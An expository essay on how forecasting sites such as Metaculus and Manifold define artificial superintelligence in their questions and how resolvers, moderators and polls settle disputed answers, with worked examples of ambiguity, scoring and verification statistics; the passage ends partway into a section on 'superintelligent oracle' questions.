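# How forecasting questions define superintelligence and how disputed answers are settled

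## How forecasting questions are written and resolved

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Several websites invite the public to forecast when, if ever, someone will build it. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and the site scores their accuracy. Polymarket and Kalshi run prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Manifold runs similar markets in its own currency. The price of a share is also a forecast. Polymarket tells new traders that a price of $0.70 for a share that pays $1 implies a 70% chance.

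Someone has to declare the answer to every forecasting question, which is usually a formality when the question is about an election or an unemployment figure. Superintelligence has no official statistic, so the question's writers must define in advance what would count, and someone must later apply that definition to an AI system the writers never saw. Forecasters who agree about AI can therefore give very different probabilities to two questions with the same headline, because the definitions can differ.

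### The parts of a question

A Metaculus question has a title, a background section, resolution criteria and often some fine print. The title summarizes the question in one line. The background explains why the question matters and what a forecaster should know. The resolution criteria are the conditions that decide the answer, and they override the background if the two conflict. Longer definitions and exceptions go in the fine print. Polymarket similarly warns traders that a market's rules, not its title, decide the answer. The rules specify a source for the answer, an end date and how to handle edge cases.

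A question's resolution criteria can easily fail to match its title. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that it is very hard to write criteria that are unambiguous and also match the title, citing a Kalshi debt market in which many traders lost real money. The participant adds that even on Metaculus, the official answer sometimes differs from the one most people would give, because of something they regard as a technicality.

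Forecasting begins on the open date and stops on the close date. The resolution date is when the author expects to know the answer, though Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* say that this date is often a guess and is not binding. For questions that ask when an event will happen, the author sets a range of dates. If the event has not happened by the end of the range, the answer is "later than" the last day. A question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster ended that way in 2022.

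The resolver is the person or body that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, the site's own administrators resolve questions, and the competition rules reserve the final decision to Metaculus "at its sole discretion". Metaculus's guidelines exclude any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the subject is important enough to justify the work. An administrator probably could not establish in that time that a machine outperforms all of humanity, so a superintelligence question needs either that exemption or a quicker way to settle the answer. For questions that could rank in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council, an individual or a group with authority over that one answer. On Manifold, the question's author normally decides, while Polymarket sends twice-disputed answers to a vote among holders of a crypto token.

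Administrators read the criteria much as a court reads a contract, with some room for common sense. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030, which everyone understands to exclude the 1945 bombings. Common sense did not settle a question on whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. The author had not known that Facebook added one before the question opened, and the question closed without a yes or no answer.

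### Outcomes, points and money

Platforms differ in how they handle annulment, which means closing a question without an answer. Metaculus administrators label a question "Ambiguous" when they cannot establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's criteria don't cover them. Metaculus introduced the "Annulled" label in April 2023, so older questions are labeled "Ambiguous" in both cases. A badly written question can also leave annulment as the only alternative to Yes, because nothing in its criteria could establish a No. Metaculus considers this a bias in the question and a source of bad incentives.

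Forecasting platforms can clarify a question while it is open. Metaculus administrators ideally do so before many people have forecast based on a different interpretation, and anyone who complains about the wording only after the question closes faces a higher standard of evidence. Administrators can also reverse a resolution that turns out to have been wrong. Polymarket publishes "additional context" in rare cases, but this must not change the question's fundamental intent.

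Metaculus forecasters compete for points, rankings and, in tournaments, prize money. Under the formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who holds a forecast of 80% throughout scores +68 if the answer is Yes and −132 if it is No, while a constant 50% forecast scores zero. A person who believes the probability is 80% can expect +28 on average from forecasting 80%, and less from entering 70% or 90%. A scoring rule is called "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus also computes a peer score, which compares forecasters with one another and sums to zero on each question, so a mistaken resolution transfers points from some forecasters to others. In a prediction market, it transfers money. A trader who buys Yes at $0.70 gains $0.30 if the resolver declares Yes and loses the full $0.70 if the resolver declares No.

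Annulment has its own drawbacks. Metaculus leaves annulled questions unscored, so nobody is penalized but forecasters' work is wasted. On Manifold, according to an older version of its *Market details*, an "N/A" reverses every transaction, including the profits of people who sold their shares long before the problem arose. A Manifold user writing in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* treats a trader's demand for N/A as a sign that the market should not get one, since traders should raise unclear wording before they bet. Polymarket can instead pay $0.50 on every share, mostly for postponed or cancelled sports fixtures, which gives a profit to anyone who bought for less.

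### What "generally superhuman" leaves open

The vocabulary of superintelligence questions comes from a few short definitions, none of which came with a test. One of the earliest is by the British mathematician Irving John Good, in a paper that History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates to 1965. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. He also forecast, in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which clearly did not happen.

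In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind range from creative work in science to wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they accomplish things that no individual can, a single person still outperforms them at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

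Both definitions give one verdict on the whole machine. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, starts lower down, with a single domain, meaning one class of problems, and grades performance there. Below the human range everything is subhuman. From there the grades run:

- par-human: roughly level with most people, ahead of them in places and behind in others;
- weakly superhuman: ahead of everyone most of the time, and ahead of most people all of the time;
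- strongly superhuman: ahead of everyone by a significant margin;
- optimal: as good as performance in that domain can possibly be.

On this account, a superintelligence is strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. Without the word "optimal", games like tic-tac-toe would disqualify every machine, because even a perfect player can only draw against a careful human. The scale works well for chess or protein folding, but it does not help classify a machine that is strongly superhuman in most domains and par-human in the rest. A forecasting question could easily have to settle such a case.

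Someone who wants to turn "generally superhuman" into resolution criteria has at least six decisions to make.

- Which tasks count? Good limited himself to intellectual activities, and Yudkowsky to cognitive domains. Bostrom's "field" is looser and takes in social skills. A question about "any task" might also cover plumbing and surgery, and then it depends on robots.
- What share of them? Good wrote "all" and Bostrom "practically every". A passage by Bostrom on Edge has "every significant cognitive domain", which leaves somebody to judge significance. One stubborn exception defeats "all" and probably leaves "practically every" standing.
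- Which people must the AI beat? The reference group could be the median adult, a working professional, the best specialist in each field or a whole organisation. Bostrom compared a machine with the best individual brains. Yudkowsky asks for more in one respect: no human group should be able to find a predictable error in a superintelligence's estimates.
- By what margin? "Far surpass" and "much smarter" both imply a wide gap without giving its size. A question that says only "better than" would accept a machine that wins slightly more often than it loses.
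- At what cost and speed? None of these definitions sets a limit. Criteria that are silent here would admit a system that matches the best mathematician after a month of computing at a price no employer would pay.
- On what evidence? The resolver might rely on test scores, a public demonstration, a panel of experts, press reports or the developer's own announcement. Each can arrive years before or after the others.

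Questions can combine different human comparison groups and ranges of tasks in many ways, and these combinations have no neat order of difficulty. A question that compares AI with the best specialists in only four subjects may resolve long before one that compares it with the average person in every job.

### Ambiguity, underspecification and how often questions fail

A question is ambiguous when one of its terms has several reasonable meanings. Metaculus gives the example "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" One reader might count a chess program that learns to hoard pawns, while another might count only a machine that disobeys its makers, and the wording allows both readings. The Metaculus guidelines use a test from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria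 had been met. When a question fails, Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower ones that each pass.

A question can also be underspecified, meaning that its criteria do not cover the situation that arises, even if every term is clear. Suppose a question is about whether an AI will beat the best human score on a named test before 2030. The test's publisher then finds errors in the answer key and issues a corrected edition, and an AI passes the old edition but not the new one. Two readers can agree on what happened and on what each word means, yet be unable to settle the question because its author never specified which edition counts. Rereading a draft will often expose an ambiguous word, but an author will notice this kind of gap only by imagining a future in which the test has changed, so the guidelines call for fall-back criteria.

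*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common such failures are on ordinary subjects. It describes a system of AI agents that search the web, draft questions and filter them. The agents wrote 14,073 questions in the autumn of 2025. Automated checks for quality, ambiguity and resolvability, plus the removal of duplicates, cut these to 1,499, all meant to resolve by the end of that year. An expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of them by hand and found that 3 needed annulment. With a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, this gives an estimated failure rate of 3.9% (4 divided by 102), with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

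In all three cases the data was missing. A US government shutdown had halted one data series, which no question writer could reasonably have prevented. The other two questions were underspecified because they named a source that did not publish the required figure. A separate group of experts reviewed the wording of 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, present their rate as better than the roughly 8% of questions that Metaculus has annulled historically. The evidence for an improvement is thin, because 8% lies inside their own interval. The two sets of questions also differ. Theirs came due within about three months and covered topics such as regulation, markets, court cases and hurricanes, while Metaculus hosts questions on many timescales. Both figures are more useful as a rough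 baseline. If about 4% to 8% of questions on familiar subjects fail, a question about superintelligence that stays open for decades is probably more likely to fail, though nobody has measured how much more likely.

In the same experiment, the automated resolver annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions and matched just one of the expert's three annulments. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro would have annulled none; every annulment came from a different model, which the team used as a tiebreaker. A low annulment rate can therefore mean that the questions were written carefully or that the resolver tends not to annul flawed ones.

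### The event and its proxy

A question can pass all these checks and still measure the wrong thing. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls such a question misaligned, meaning that its wording doesn't match its intent. His example is a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department declined to give it on security grounds, so the market resolved No. Gil does not think the question's writers were obviously careless, since the department's reports normally track launches well.

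The department's confirmation was a proxy, a checkable event that stands in for the one people care about. A proxy is harmless as long as both events turn out the same way. When the stakes are high, they can turn out differently, because traders may find it easier to change the proxy than to predict it. In one Polymarket market, traders bet on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, and deleted tweets lowered the count. Someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more if he deleted a batch of tweets. He deleted them, and several people made over $10,000 each.

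Question writers can avoid proxies by using looser criteria and trusting a judge to follow the spirit of the question. Gil thinks this can be the better choice when no precise wording would capture the point, provided that forecasters trust the judge and can guess the ruling. He also describes a bet two people made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat dish for under $100 by the end of 2021. When the bet came due, they could not agree on what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, so they brought in an arbiter, who was still unsure of the verdict afterwards.

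Proper scoring does not remove the problem. It rewards an honest probability that the resolver will declare Yes, and that number can sit well away from the probability of the event. The rule of total probability connects the two:

P(yes) = P(event) × P(yes given event) + P(no event) × P(yes given no event)

Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by some date. She gives the question an 80% chance of resolving Yes if it arrives and a 10% chance if it doesn't, perhaps because an exaggerated press report or an inflated test score satisfies the criteria. Her forecast should then be 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.08 + 0.09, or 17%. More than half of that figure comes from false positives, in which the question resolves Yes without superintelligence. If the question does resolve Yes, she should be only 47% confident that superintelligence has arrived (0.08 divided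 by 0.17).

The false-positive rate has a large effect on the forecast because superintelligence is unlikely, so even a small error rate applies to most possible outcomes. Cutting that rate from 10% to 1% lowers her forecast from 17% to 8.9%, slightly below her real belief of 10%. The forecast also moves less than her belief does in response to news about AI. If she doubles her estimate of superintelligence from 10% to 20%, her forecast under the original numbers should rise by only seven points, from 17% to 24%.

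Annulment also makes forecasts harder to interpret. If a platform doesn't score annulled questions, forecasters do best by giving the probability of Yes assuming the question resolves Yes or No. Their forecasts therefore leave out any future in which the question is annulled because its criteria no longer work, and the arrival of superintelligence might well be such a future.

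## Manifold's superintelligence markets: the author's judgement and the users' vote

On Manifold, a market's author normally decides the answer. A user called RemNi wrote a series of superintelligence markets there, with the same definition but a different year's deadline for each. A typical one, *Will we get ASI before 2031?*, resolves Yes if a system that fits the definition "is created and publicly announced" before January 1, 2031. Traders can't convert Manifold's currency, mana, to cash.

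### One definition, two thresholds

The description's first sentence refers to AI that surpasses human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest", including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This is close to Bostrom's wording. The last sentence refers to machines "distinctly superior to the best human brains in every field", such as scientific understanding, general knowledge and emotional intelligence. RemNi probably meant the last sentence to restate the first, but it is stricter.

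Suppose that in 2030 a company releases a system that outperforms the best people at mathematics, medicine, law and nearly everything else, but readers and critics still clearly prefer the best human novelists. The market would resolve Yes under the description's first sentence, because one gap among hundreds of domains is compatible with "virtually all", but No under the last sentence, because fiction is a field. RemNi never said which sentence takes priority.

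The two sentences also use different human reference groups, since the first compares the machine with "humans" and the last with the best humans. A system that beats an ordinary adult at everything but loses to specialists in a third of all fields might pass on a generous reading of the first sentence, but it would fail the last. Another Manifold market avoids both conflicts by defining ASI as AI that can do any cognitive task better than "100% of the unenhanced biological human population". That definition is much stricter, because a single person who is still better at one task would prevent a Yes.

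Because a superintelligence must be announced as well as created, a delayed announcement can change how a market resolves. If a laboratory finished one in November 2030 and revealed it in February 2031, the 2031 market would resolve No and the 2032 market Yes. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?*, from a related series by RemNi, expects companies to have stronger incentives to "go dark" once AI systems begin improving themselves. If so, a delay between creation and announcement is most likely in the period these markets cover. RemNi also didn't specify who has to make the announcement, or whether launching the system as an ordinary product, without calling it superintelligent, would count. A false announcement shouldn't be enough, because the system must also exist, but the criteria include no test or source for checking that it does.

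### The prices

Traders gave these probabilities on April 17, 2025. The AGI column comes from RemNi's companion series on AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

| Deadline | ASI | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 6% | 11% |
| Before 2028 | 8% | 29% |
| Before 2029 | 13% | 48% |
| Before 2030 | 24% | 60% |
| Before 2031 | 33% | 63% |
| Before 2032 | 41% | 68% |
| Before 2033 | 47% | 69% |
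| Before 2034 | 50% | 73% |
| Before 2035 | 54% | 74% |
| Before 2036 | 59% | 76% |

The ASI prices reached 50% at a deadline about five years later than the AGI prices did. Subtracting the price for one year's deadline from the price for the next gives the probability for a single year. The most likely year for superintelligence was 2029, at 11 points (24% minus 13%).

That peak is weak evidence. Two weeks earlier, on April 3, the price for ASI before 2030 was 18% and the price for ASI before 2029 was 12%, according to a copy of Manifold's AGI market for 2028. The implied probability of ASI arriving in 2029 had therefore almost doubled, from 6% to 11%, while the prices for the two earliest deadlines had not changed. Only about 60 people had traded in the 2031 market, so a few bets could easily have caused the jump.

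Prices in RemNi's AGI markets have roughly halved since then. AGI before 2028 fell from 29% to 15% by May 9, 2026, and AGI before 2027 fell from 11% to 5% by February 2026. That same month, a trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* linked a *Nature* article arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Part of any such fall comes from the deadline getting closer. When someone asked about an earlier drop in the 2027 market, one trader attributed it to fading hype about new models. Another supposed that people had realized RemNi was gone and that moderators, who would be "predictably more conservative", would decide instead. If the second trader is right, some of the decline reflects expectations about Manifold's moderators rather than about AI.

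### Who decides, and who can overrule them

Manifold's FAQ lets authors resolve markets by their own judgement, so a question can be as subjective as whether the author will enjoy the metaverse. Authors can also resolve a Yes/No market to a percentage if they think the answer lies between the two. Only moderators and staff can annul a market by resolving it to N/A.

In its *Guidance for running a market*, Manifold expects authors in return to clarify criteria that are too vague, or that events have made unworkable, and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. Authors seem to follow this guidance inconsistently. Jacob Pfau, a PhD student who also works on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, complained in 2024 that most question writers were too inactive or lazy to deal with concerns raised in the comments. He guessed that 66% of AI questions on Manifold were ambiguous enough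 to shift his probability by more than ten points, against 33% on Metaculus. These are one experienced user's impressions, made without a count. He proposed that users vote on whether a question is well defined, or that authors earn a badge for having no unanswered queries.

A trader who thinks an author has resolved a market wrongly can report it to the moderators. Their power to change the answer depends on how clear the mistake is, under Manifold's rules for moderators:

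- If the author admits a mistake and asks for help, they can reverse the resolution.
- If everyone agrees that the resolution contradicts the criteria, they can correct it and warn the author.
- If the author resolved early but is very probably right, they ask the author to reopen the market. If the author refuses, they leave it alone unless later events change the answer.
- If the resolution is defensible, "even if poorly", they can comment but can't change it.

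Contradictory criteria give a market's author more power over how it resolves. The description has a sentence supporting each answer in the novelist case, so RemNi could have resolved it either way, and the moderators would have had to accept the decision.

Authors may also bet in their own markets. The first time an author profits substantially from an ambiguous resolution, moderators give a warning and the benefit of the doubt, unless the fraud is very obvious. After fraud or a repeat offence, they correct the answer if there is a correct one, annul the market if there isn't, and report the author for a possible fine or ban. Manifold used to be less strict. According to an early FAQ, the site did nothing if an author resolved a market incorrectly or never resolved it, because it wanted markets to be about as free as Twitter polls.

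James Grugett, one of Manifold's founders, has defended authors' freedom to resolve markets by their own judgement on the grounds that anyone who dislikes a resolution can stop betting in that author's markets. This protects traders reasonably well when an author resolves a market every week, but much less on superintelligence, where they may wait ten years for one resolution and only then learn how the author judges.

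Some authors have tried other arrangements. In Manifold's *Will the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) be a large language model (LLM)?*, the author will decide what counts as an ASI by a US Supreme Court justice's standard, "I know it when I see it", and promises not to bet. A commenter replied that the ASI would have killed the author before they could decide. In Manifold's *AI singularity props*, a 2026 market on a collection of AI milestones, an AI clarifies the criteria on request and checks current sources for whether any milestone has been reached.

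### What happened when RemNi left

Manifold's moderators treat an author as inactive after two weeks without a bet, a comment or a new market. If the answer is obvious, they may resolve an inactive author's market themselves, but they message an active author first and allow one day for a response. If the answer isn't obvious, they first try to reach the author, and Manifold tells them that waiting a couple of months is better than resolving the market N/A. After that, three moderators must all agree that the evidence favours one interpretation strongly enough, or the market resolves N/A.

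RemNi deleted the account sometime before November 2025. Manifold keeps a deleted user's markets open, so the moderators now have to resolve the series. One of them, dreev, asked traders for their views in the comments on the market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and disclosed that he was betting heavily on No. He first suggested copying the criteria of a market about a strict Turing test, in which expert judges question an AI and several humans by text and try to pick out the machine. Several traders objected. Some had apparently bet No because they thought RemNi would never accept a Turing test. Another said the idea could work for the AGI markets but not for the ASI ones.

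The main alternative was the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could use in place of a person working remotely. The trader Dulaman thought this definition was too weak, because a program could replace a human coder without being able to "learn quickly" and "learn from experience", which RemNi's definition of AGI requires.

On November 2, 2025, another moderator, Stralor, linked RemNi's AGI markets to dreev's market, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* If dreev's market resolves No for a given year and every earlier year, RemNi's market for that year also resolves No. If dreev's resolves Yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty".

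This asymmetry makes sense if dreev's standard is the easier one to meet, since an AI that fails an easy test also fails a harder one. But his standard is harder in one respect, because he excludes any system that is both slower and more expensive than a human worker, while RemNi set no limit on speed or cost. An AI that could do everything a person can, but more slowly and at greater expense, would fit RemNi's definition and still produce a No through the link.

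Dreev judges his market and bets in it, and its definition was still unfinished in April 2025. He promised to explain his reasoning and to hand the final decision to someone else "if needed", but acknowledged that traders would have to trust him to decide when it was needed. One trader sold his shares because he didn't think people should bet on judgement calls.

For the ASI markets, dreev proposed doing nothing until an AGI market resolves Yes. He thought superintelligence would be easier to recognize because he took it to mean "incomprehensible machine gods", after which either everyone dies or people cure death. Dulaman replied that this was very clearly not the definition RemNi had used, and he is right about the wording. A machine could surpass the best specialist in every field for months or years before medicine cured death, if it ever did. A trader who expects the moderators to use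 dreev's definition should bid less for Yes than one who expects them to follow the market's description, even if the two agree about the future of AI.

### Whether one domain is enough

Other traders disagree about whether a superintelligence has to be general. Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is about whether the first superintelligence will become more powerful than any single government before a second one exists. The market's author resolves it by their own judgement, with clarifications from JacyAnthis, the user whose prediction it is based on.

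In early 2023 a trader called firstuserhere argued in the comments that people should not assume superintelligences are general. One might master a hundred domains and another a different, partly overlapping set, so several could exist before anyone built a true AGI. JacyAnthis replied that superintelligence is a kind of AGI. If vastly superhuman ability in a single domain were enough, he said, the definition would need many ad hoc exceptions to exclude existing AI systems.

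The choice between these readings would decide how the market resolves. Game-playing programs have been far better than any human at chess and Go for years, and none of them is more powerful than a government. On the single-domain reading, several superintelligences already exist and none is dominant, which meets the condition for No. Nothing relevant has happened yet on JacyAnthis's reading.

JacyAnthis has the better case on the wording, because hardly anyone would have bet on the question if chess programs had already settled it. But firstuserhere raised a harder problem. He described how AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, played one move that experts found brilliant and others that looked stupid until it won. He concluded that people can't easily tell where one domain ends and another begins, and that a system that appears able to do virtually anything might still fail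 in a domain nobody had tried. RemNi's series has the same problem, because "virtually all domains" can't be checked without a list of domains, and RemNi didn't provide one.

### Defining superintelligence by IQ

A single number would avoid the need for a list. Manifold's *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?* invited traders to choose one. By December 2025 the shares stood at:

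- 41% for "Other, or the highest maximum theoretical IQ"
- 18% for a separate "Other"
- 13% for an IQ equivalent to a human's
- 12% for 460, about twice the highest human score its author knew of
- 6% for 250
- 5% for around 200
- 5% for around 2,280

Only eight people had traded in the market, so the percentages mean very little. The author called it a poll, but it ran as a market, and the description gives no rule for choosing the winning answer.

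The comments are more useful. A user called osmarks pointed out that IQ works for people because those who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so a good vocabulary predicts good reasoning. AI systems don't share that pattern. A model can have a superhuman vocabulary and still reason poorly, which makes a high score on one part of the test a poor predictor of its scores on the rest.

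He also objected to the arithmetic. An IQ score gives a person's rank in the population, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so "double the average IQ" does not describe an amount of intelligence. If scores followed the normal curve all the way up, an IQ of 200 would occur in about one person in 76 billion, which is roughly nine times the number of people alive. An IQ of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the mean, or about one person in 10²³, so there would be nobody to compare such a machine with.

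A third objection, from the user mariopasquato, was that a test has a finite number of questions. Two systems that answer all of them correctly get the same score, even if one is far more capable, so nobody could tell an IQ of 250 from one of 300.

The market's author defended IQ as a rough equivalent, like horsepower for engines. But horsepower measures one physical quantity, and commenters objected that machine intelligence isn't a single quantity. osmarks argued that anyone who already knows what they mean by superintelligence should use that definition instead of looking for an IQ to match it. He suggested ratings based on how often one system beats another, but doubted they would capture everything people care about.

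### Letting the users vote

Another Manifold market dispenses with a definition altogether. It asks whether six months or fewer will pass between Manifold "declaring" AGI and declaring superintelligence, and it works as follows:

1. Every month, users answer a poll on whether "weak" AGI exists. The poll does not define AGI, except to say that a weak system needn't be able to manipulate the physical world.
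2. From September 2024, a nearly identical monthly poll asks about weak superintelligence, which also has no definition.
3. The first month in which the AGI poll gets more Yes than No answers starts a clock.
4. If the superintelligence poll gets a majority within six months, the market resolves Yes. If seven or more months pass first, it resolves No. It also resolves Yes if the superintelligence majority comes first.

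The author considers other AGI markets less scientific because one person chooses their criteria arbitrarily. A similar Manifold market, *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, gives a more careful reason for leaving the meaning of "AGI" to future voters. It takes this "descriptive" approach because nobody knows which of the many proposed definitions people will eventually adopt.

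These markets are far easier to settle than RemNi's because anyone can count votes. They don't depend on a laboratory's cooperation or on a test that could become outdated. Each voter decides the novelist case privately, so no judge has to rule on it.

The drawback is that these markets forecast opinion. The first market's author presents it as a way to predict takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. But it measures the time between when Manifold users accept that AGI exists and when they accept that superintelligence does. Suppose developers build AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2030, but most users refuse to call anything AGI until late 2029 and then accept superintelligence a few months later. The market would resolve Yes, for a fast takeoff, although the real gap was three years. Such late recognition is quite plausible. On a Manifold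 market that depends on a survey about whether AGI exists, one commenter expects superintelligence to arrive several years before people agree that AGI has, because they keep raising the standard for it.

The opposite error is also possible. A third of respondents already believed weak AGI existed when the first market opened. If a majority had soon come to agree because they used the term loosely, the deadline would have passed long before any superintelligence existed, however fast the later stages were.

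A majority can also be an accident. If 45% of users believe AGI exists and 50 of them, chosen at random, answer the poll, Yes will beat No about one time in five. With a fresh random sample each month, the chance of at least one such majority in six months is about 73%. Real polls probably draw many of the same people every time, which lowers that figure, but the rules start the clock after a single month and don't stop it if opinion swings back. Traders can vote in the polls they have bet on as well. The yearly market excludes results that someone has "botted, hacked or manipulated", and the monthly one has no such rule. Nor does either market restrict voting to humans, and by February 2026 an account that describes itself as three AI agents was trading and commenting on Manifold's AGI markets. (It told the other traders that it was not AGI.)

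When the monthly market opened, the trend in its AGI poll pointed to a majority in February 2025. By September 2025, the market's description still recorded no majority in either poll. The yearly market was still open in April 2026, but only six people had traded in it. They gave 2024 and 2025 a 3% chance each of being the first year that a majority would say had AGI, gave 2026 a 9% chance, and spread the remaining probability fairly evenly over the following decade.

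The yearly market ran into the same problem as RemNi's when its author went on hiatus. Another user created the poll about 2024 in case the author didn't return in time. The market's description mentions only polls that the author runs, so if a substitute poll produces a majority, someone will have to decide whether it counts.

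## Metaculus's superintelligence question: equal to the best humans at any task

One Metaculus question defines superintelligence in far more detail than any of Manifold's. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, the Metaculus user casens (2021) asked forecasters how many months would pass between the first "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Weak AGI is a lower standard, which another Metaculus question defines by a list of tests. Forecasters can spread their probability over gaps from one day to 600 months (50 years) and assign some of it to shorter or longer gaps.

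Since the answer is a length of time, people can forecast it without predicting when weak AGI will arrive. The resolver still needs two dates, and a mistake about either one changes the answer.

### The definition

An AI counts as superintelligent if it can do "any task humans can perform in 2021" at least as well as the best humans in each domain. The examples include professional e-sports, physical sports, preparing and serving food, psychotherapy, art, software design and scientific insights that could have won a Nobel prize in 2021.

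Because the year is fixed, an AI doesn't have to master a profession that people invent in 2028. But it's unclear whether the year applies to the people as well as the tasks. For example, casens left open whether an AI has to match the mathematicians of 2021 or those of 2035, who might be much better because they trained with AI tutors.

Some of the tasks will also be hard to reproduce. E-sports publishers keep changing their games, so by 2030 nobody may still play the 2021 versions well. In the Nobel example, Benjamin List and David MacMillan shared the 2021 chemistry prize for work they had published in 2000, which is already in the training data of any AI trained on the internet. A judge would instead have to look for a comparable new insight and decide whether it deserved a prize that often comes decades after the work.

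The definition sets no margin, so a tie with the best humans is enough, whereas Good and Bostrom both required a wide gap. But it covers a much wider range of tasks than their definitions do, so a machine that Good would have called ultraintelligent could fail to qualify because it was bad at a physical task such as football.

Taken literally, "any task" includes things that only humans could do in 2021, such as giving birth, donating blood and competing in the Tokyo Olympics. A sensible administrator would ignore these, but psychotherapy is harder to judge. If patients recover equally well with an AI but say they would rather have talked to a person, it is unclear whether the AI is as good as the best therapists. Group achievements are also hard to judge. NASA landed a rover on Mars in February 2021, so humans could do it, but no individual could have done it alone.

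The AI may design "sub-agents" to do tasks for it, such as robots that beat professional footballers but can't perform brain surgery. This answers the objection that no single body would suit every task, but it is unclear whether the AI must also get the robots built. An AI that produced a perfect blueprint for a robot surgeon but had no factory to build it has arguably met the definition, though nobody could confirm that the robot worked.

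For any given task, the AI must either be able to do it already or be able to learn it in less than seven days. casens added this limit because it may be hard to say when a steadily improving system has become good enough at everything. The limit applies to each task separately, so learning 100 unfamiliar tasks one after another could take almost two years. It covers only the time spent learning, so an AI that learned psychotherapy within a week could still take months to treat a patient.

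During that week the AI is supposed to be free of outside constraints, with internet access and computing resources similar to those of other AIs of its time. A developer's restrictions therefore can't disqualify a capable system. But a cautious developer that suspected it had built a superintelligence would probably keep it off the open internet. The resolver would then have to estimate what the system could have done without restrictions.

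The question depends on "widespread media and historical consensus", and the criteria name no tester. One critic objected that such a consensus doesn't require anyone to automate a single task, let alone all of them. The objection is fair. The consensus is presumably meant to be about the definition above, but journalists will not wait for robots that can play football before they call a system superintelligent, and historians will use whatever meaning the word has by then. An administrator who followed the consensus could resolve the question years before one who insisted on the definition.

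Historians may also revise the dates. In Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known, how many hours*, forecasters estimate how much earlier than its public debut historians will decide the first AGI came online. The median of 60 forecasters was 1,210 hours, or about 50 days, and they gave a 17% chance to more than 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. A shift of 50 days would change the answer by more than half if superintelligence follows weak AGI within three months, but would hardly matter if it takes several years.

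### Why "any task" is hard to verify

Suppose Metaculus did appoint a tester, who gave a real superintelligence 100 tasks from the definition, all of which it can do. If the judges wrongly fail it on any one task only 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that it passes every task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A more thorough test lowers the chance further, to under 1% with 500 tasks.

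The tester could instead require 95 passes out of 100, which the superintelligence would achieve 99.9% of the time. But many systems that don't meet the definition of superintelligence would usually pass too. If the judges also wrongly pass 1% of failed attempts, an AI that cannot do three of the tasks at all would pass about 93% of the time. It would be better to keep the requirement of 100 and let the AI repeat any task it fails in front of new judges.

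| Rule | AI that can do all 100 tasks | AI that cannot do 3 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Pass all 100 | 37% | almost 0% |
| Pass at least 95 | 99.9% | 93% |
| Pass all 100, with one retry per task | 99% | almost 0% |

The retry helps only if the judges' errors are random. A panel convinced that no machine can offer real emotional support will fail the AI again, as will the next panel if its members share that belief. Correlated errors can also raise the AI's chance of passing everything at the first attempt. That chance would be well above 37% if the judges tended to make all their mistakes on the same day.

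Even perfect judges could miss an AI's failures, because they could check only a sample of tasks. An AI that fails at 1% of all human tasks has a 37% chance of passing all 100 tasks in a random sample. Passing all 100 rules out only failure rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence. If there were 10,000 distinct human tasks, the AI could still fail at about 300 of them. There is also no list of everything humans could do in 2021 from which to draw the sample.

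Judging even a single task can require a large trial. Suppose 2% of patients die after a certain operation when the best surgeons perform it, and 3% die when the AI does. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 3,800 operations by each. The difference would matter to patients, but few surgeons are among the best in the world, so there are few who could do the operations.

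The exact definition matters less if progress is abrupt. If an AI went from weak AGI to curing most diseases and running fleets of its own robots within a month, hardly anyone would ask about the 2% and the 3%. The definition is hardest to apply when progress is slow or uneven and systems spend years slightly better than the best humans in some fields and slightly worse in others.

### The superintelligent oracle

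In May 2020, Barnett's question *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* had counted from the same starting point to a narrower kind of system, a "superintelligent oracle". In the AI literature, an oracle only answers questions, so it doesn't play football or cook and needs no robots.

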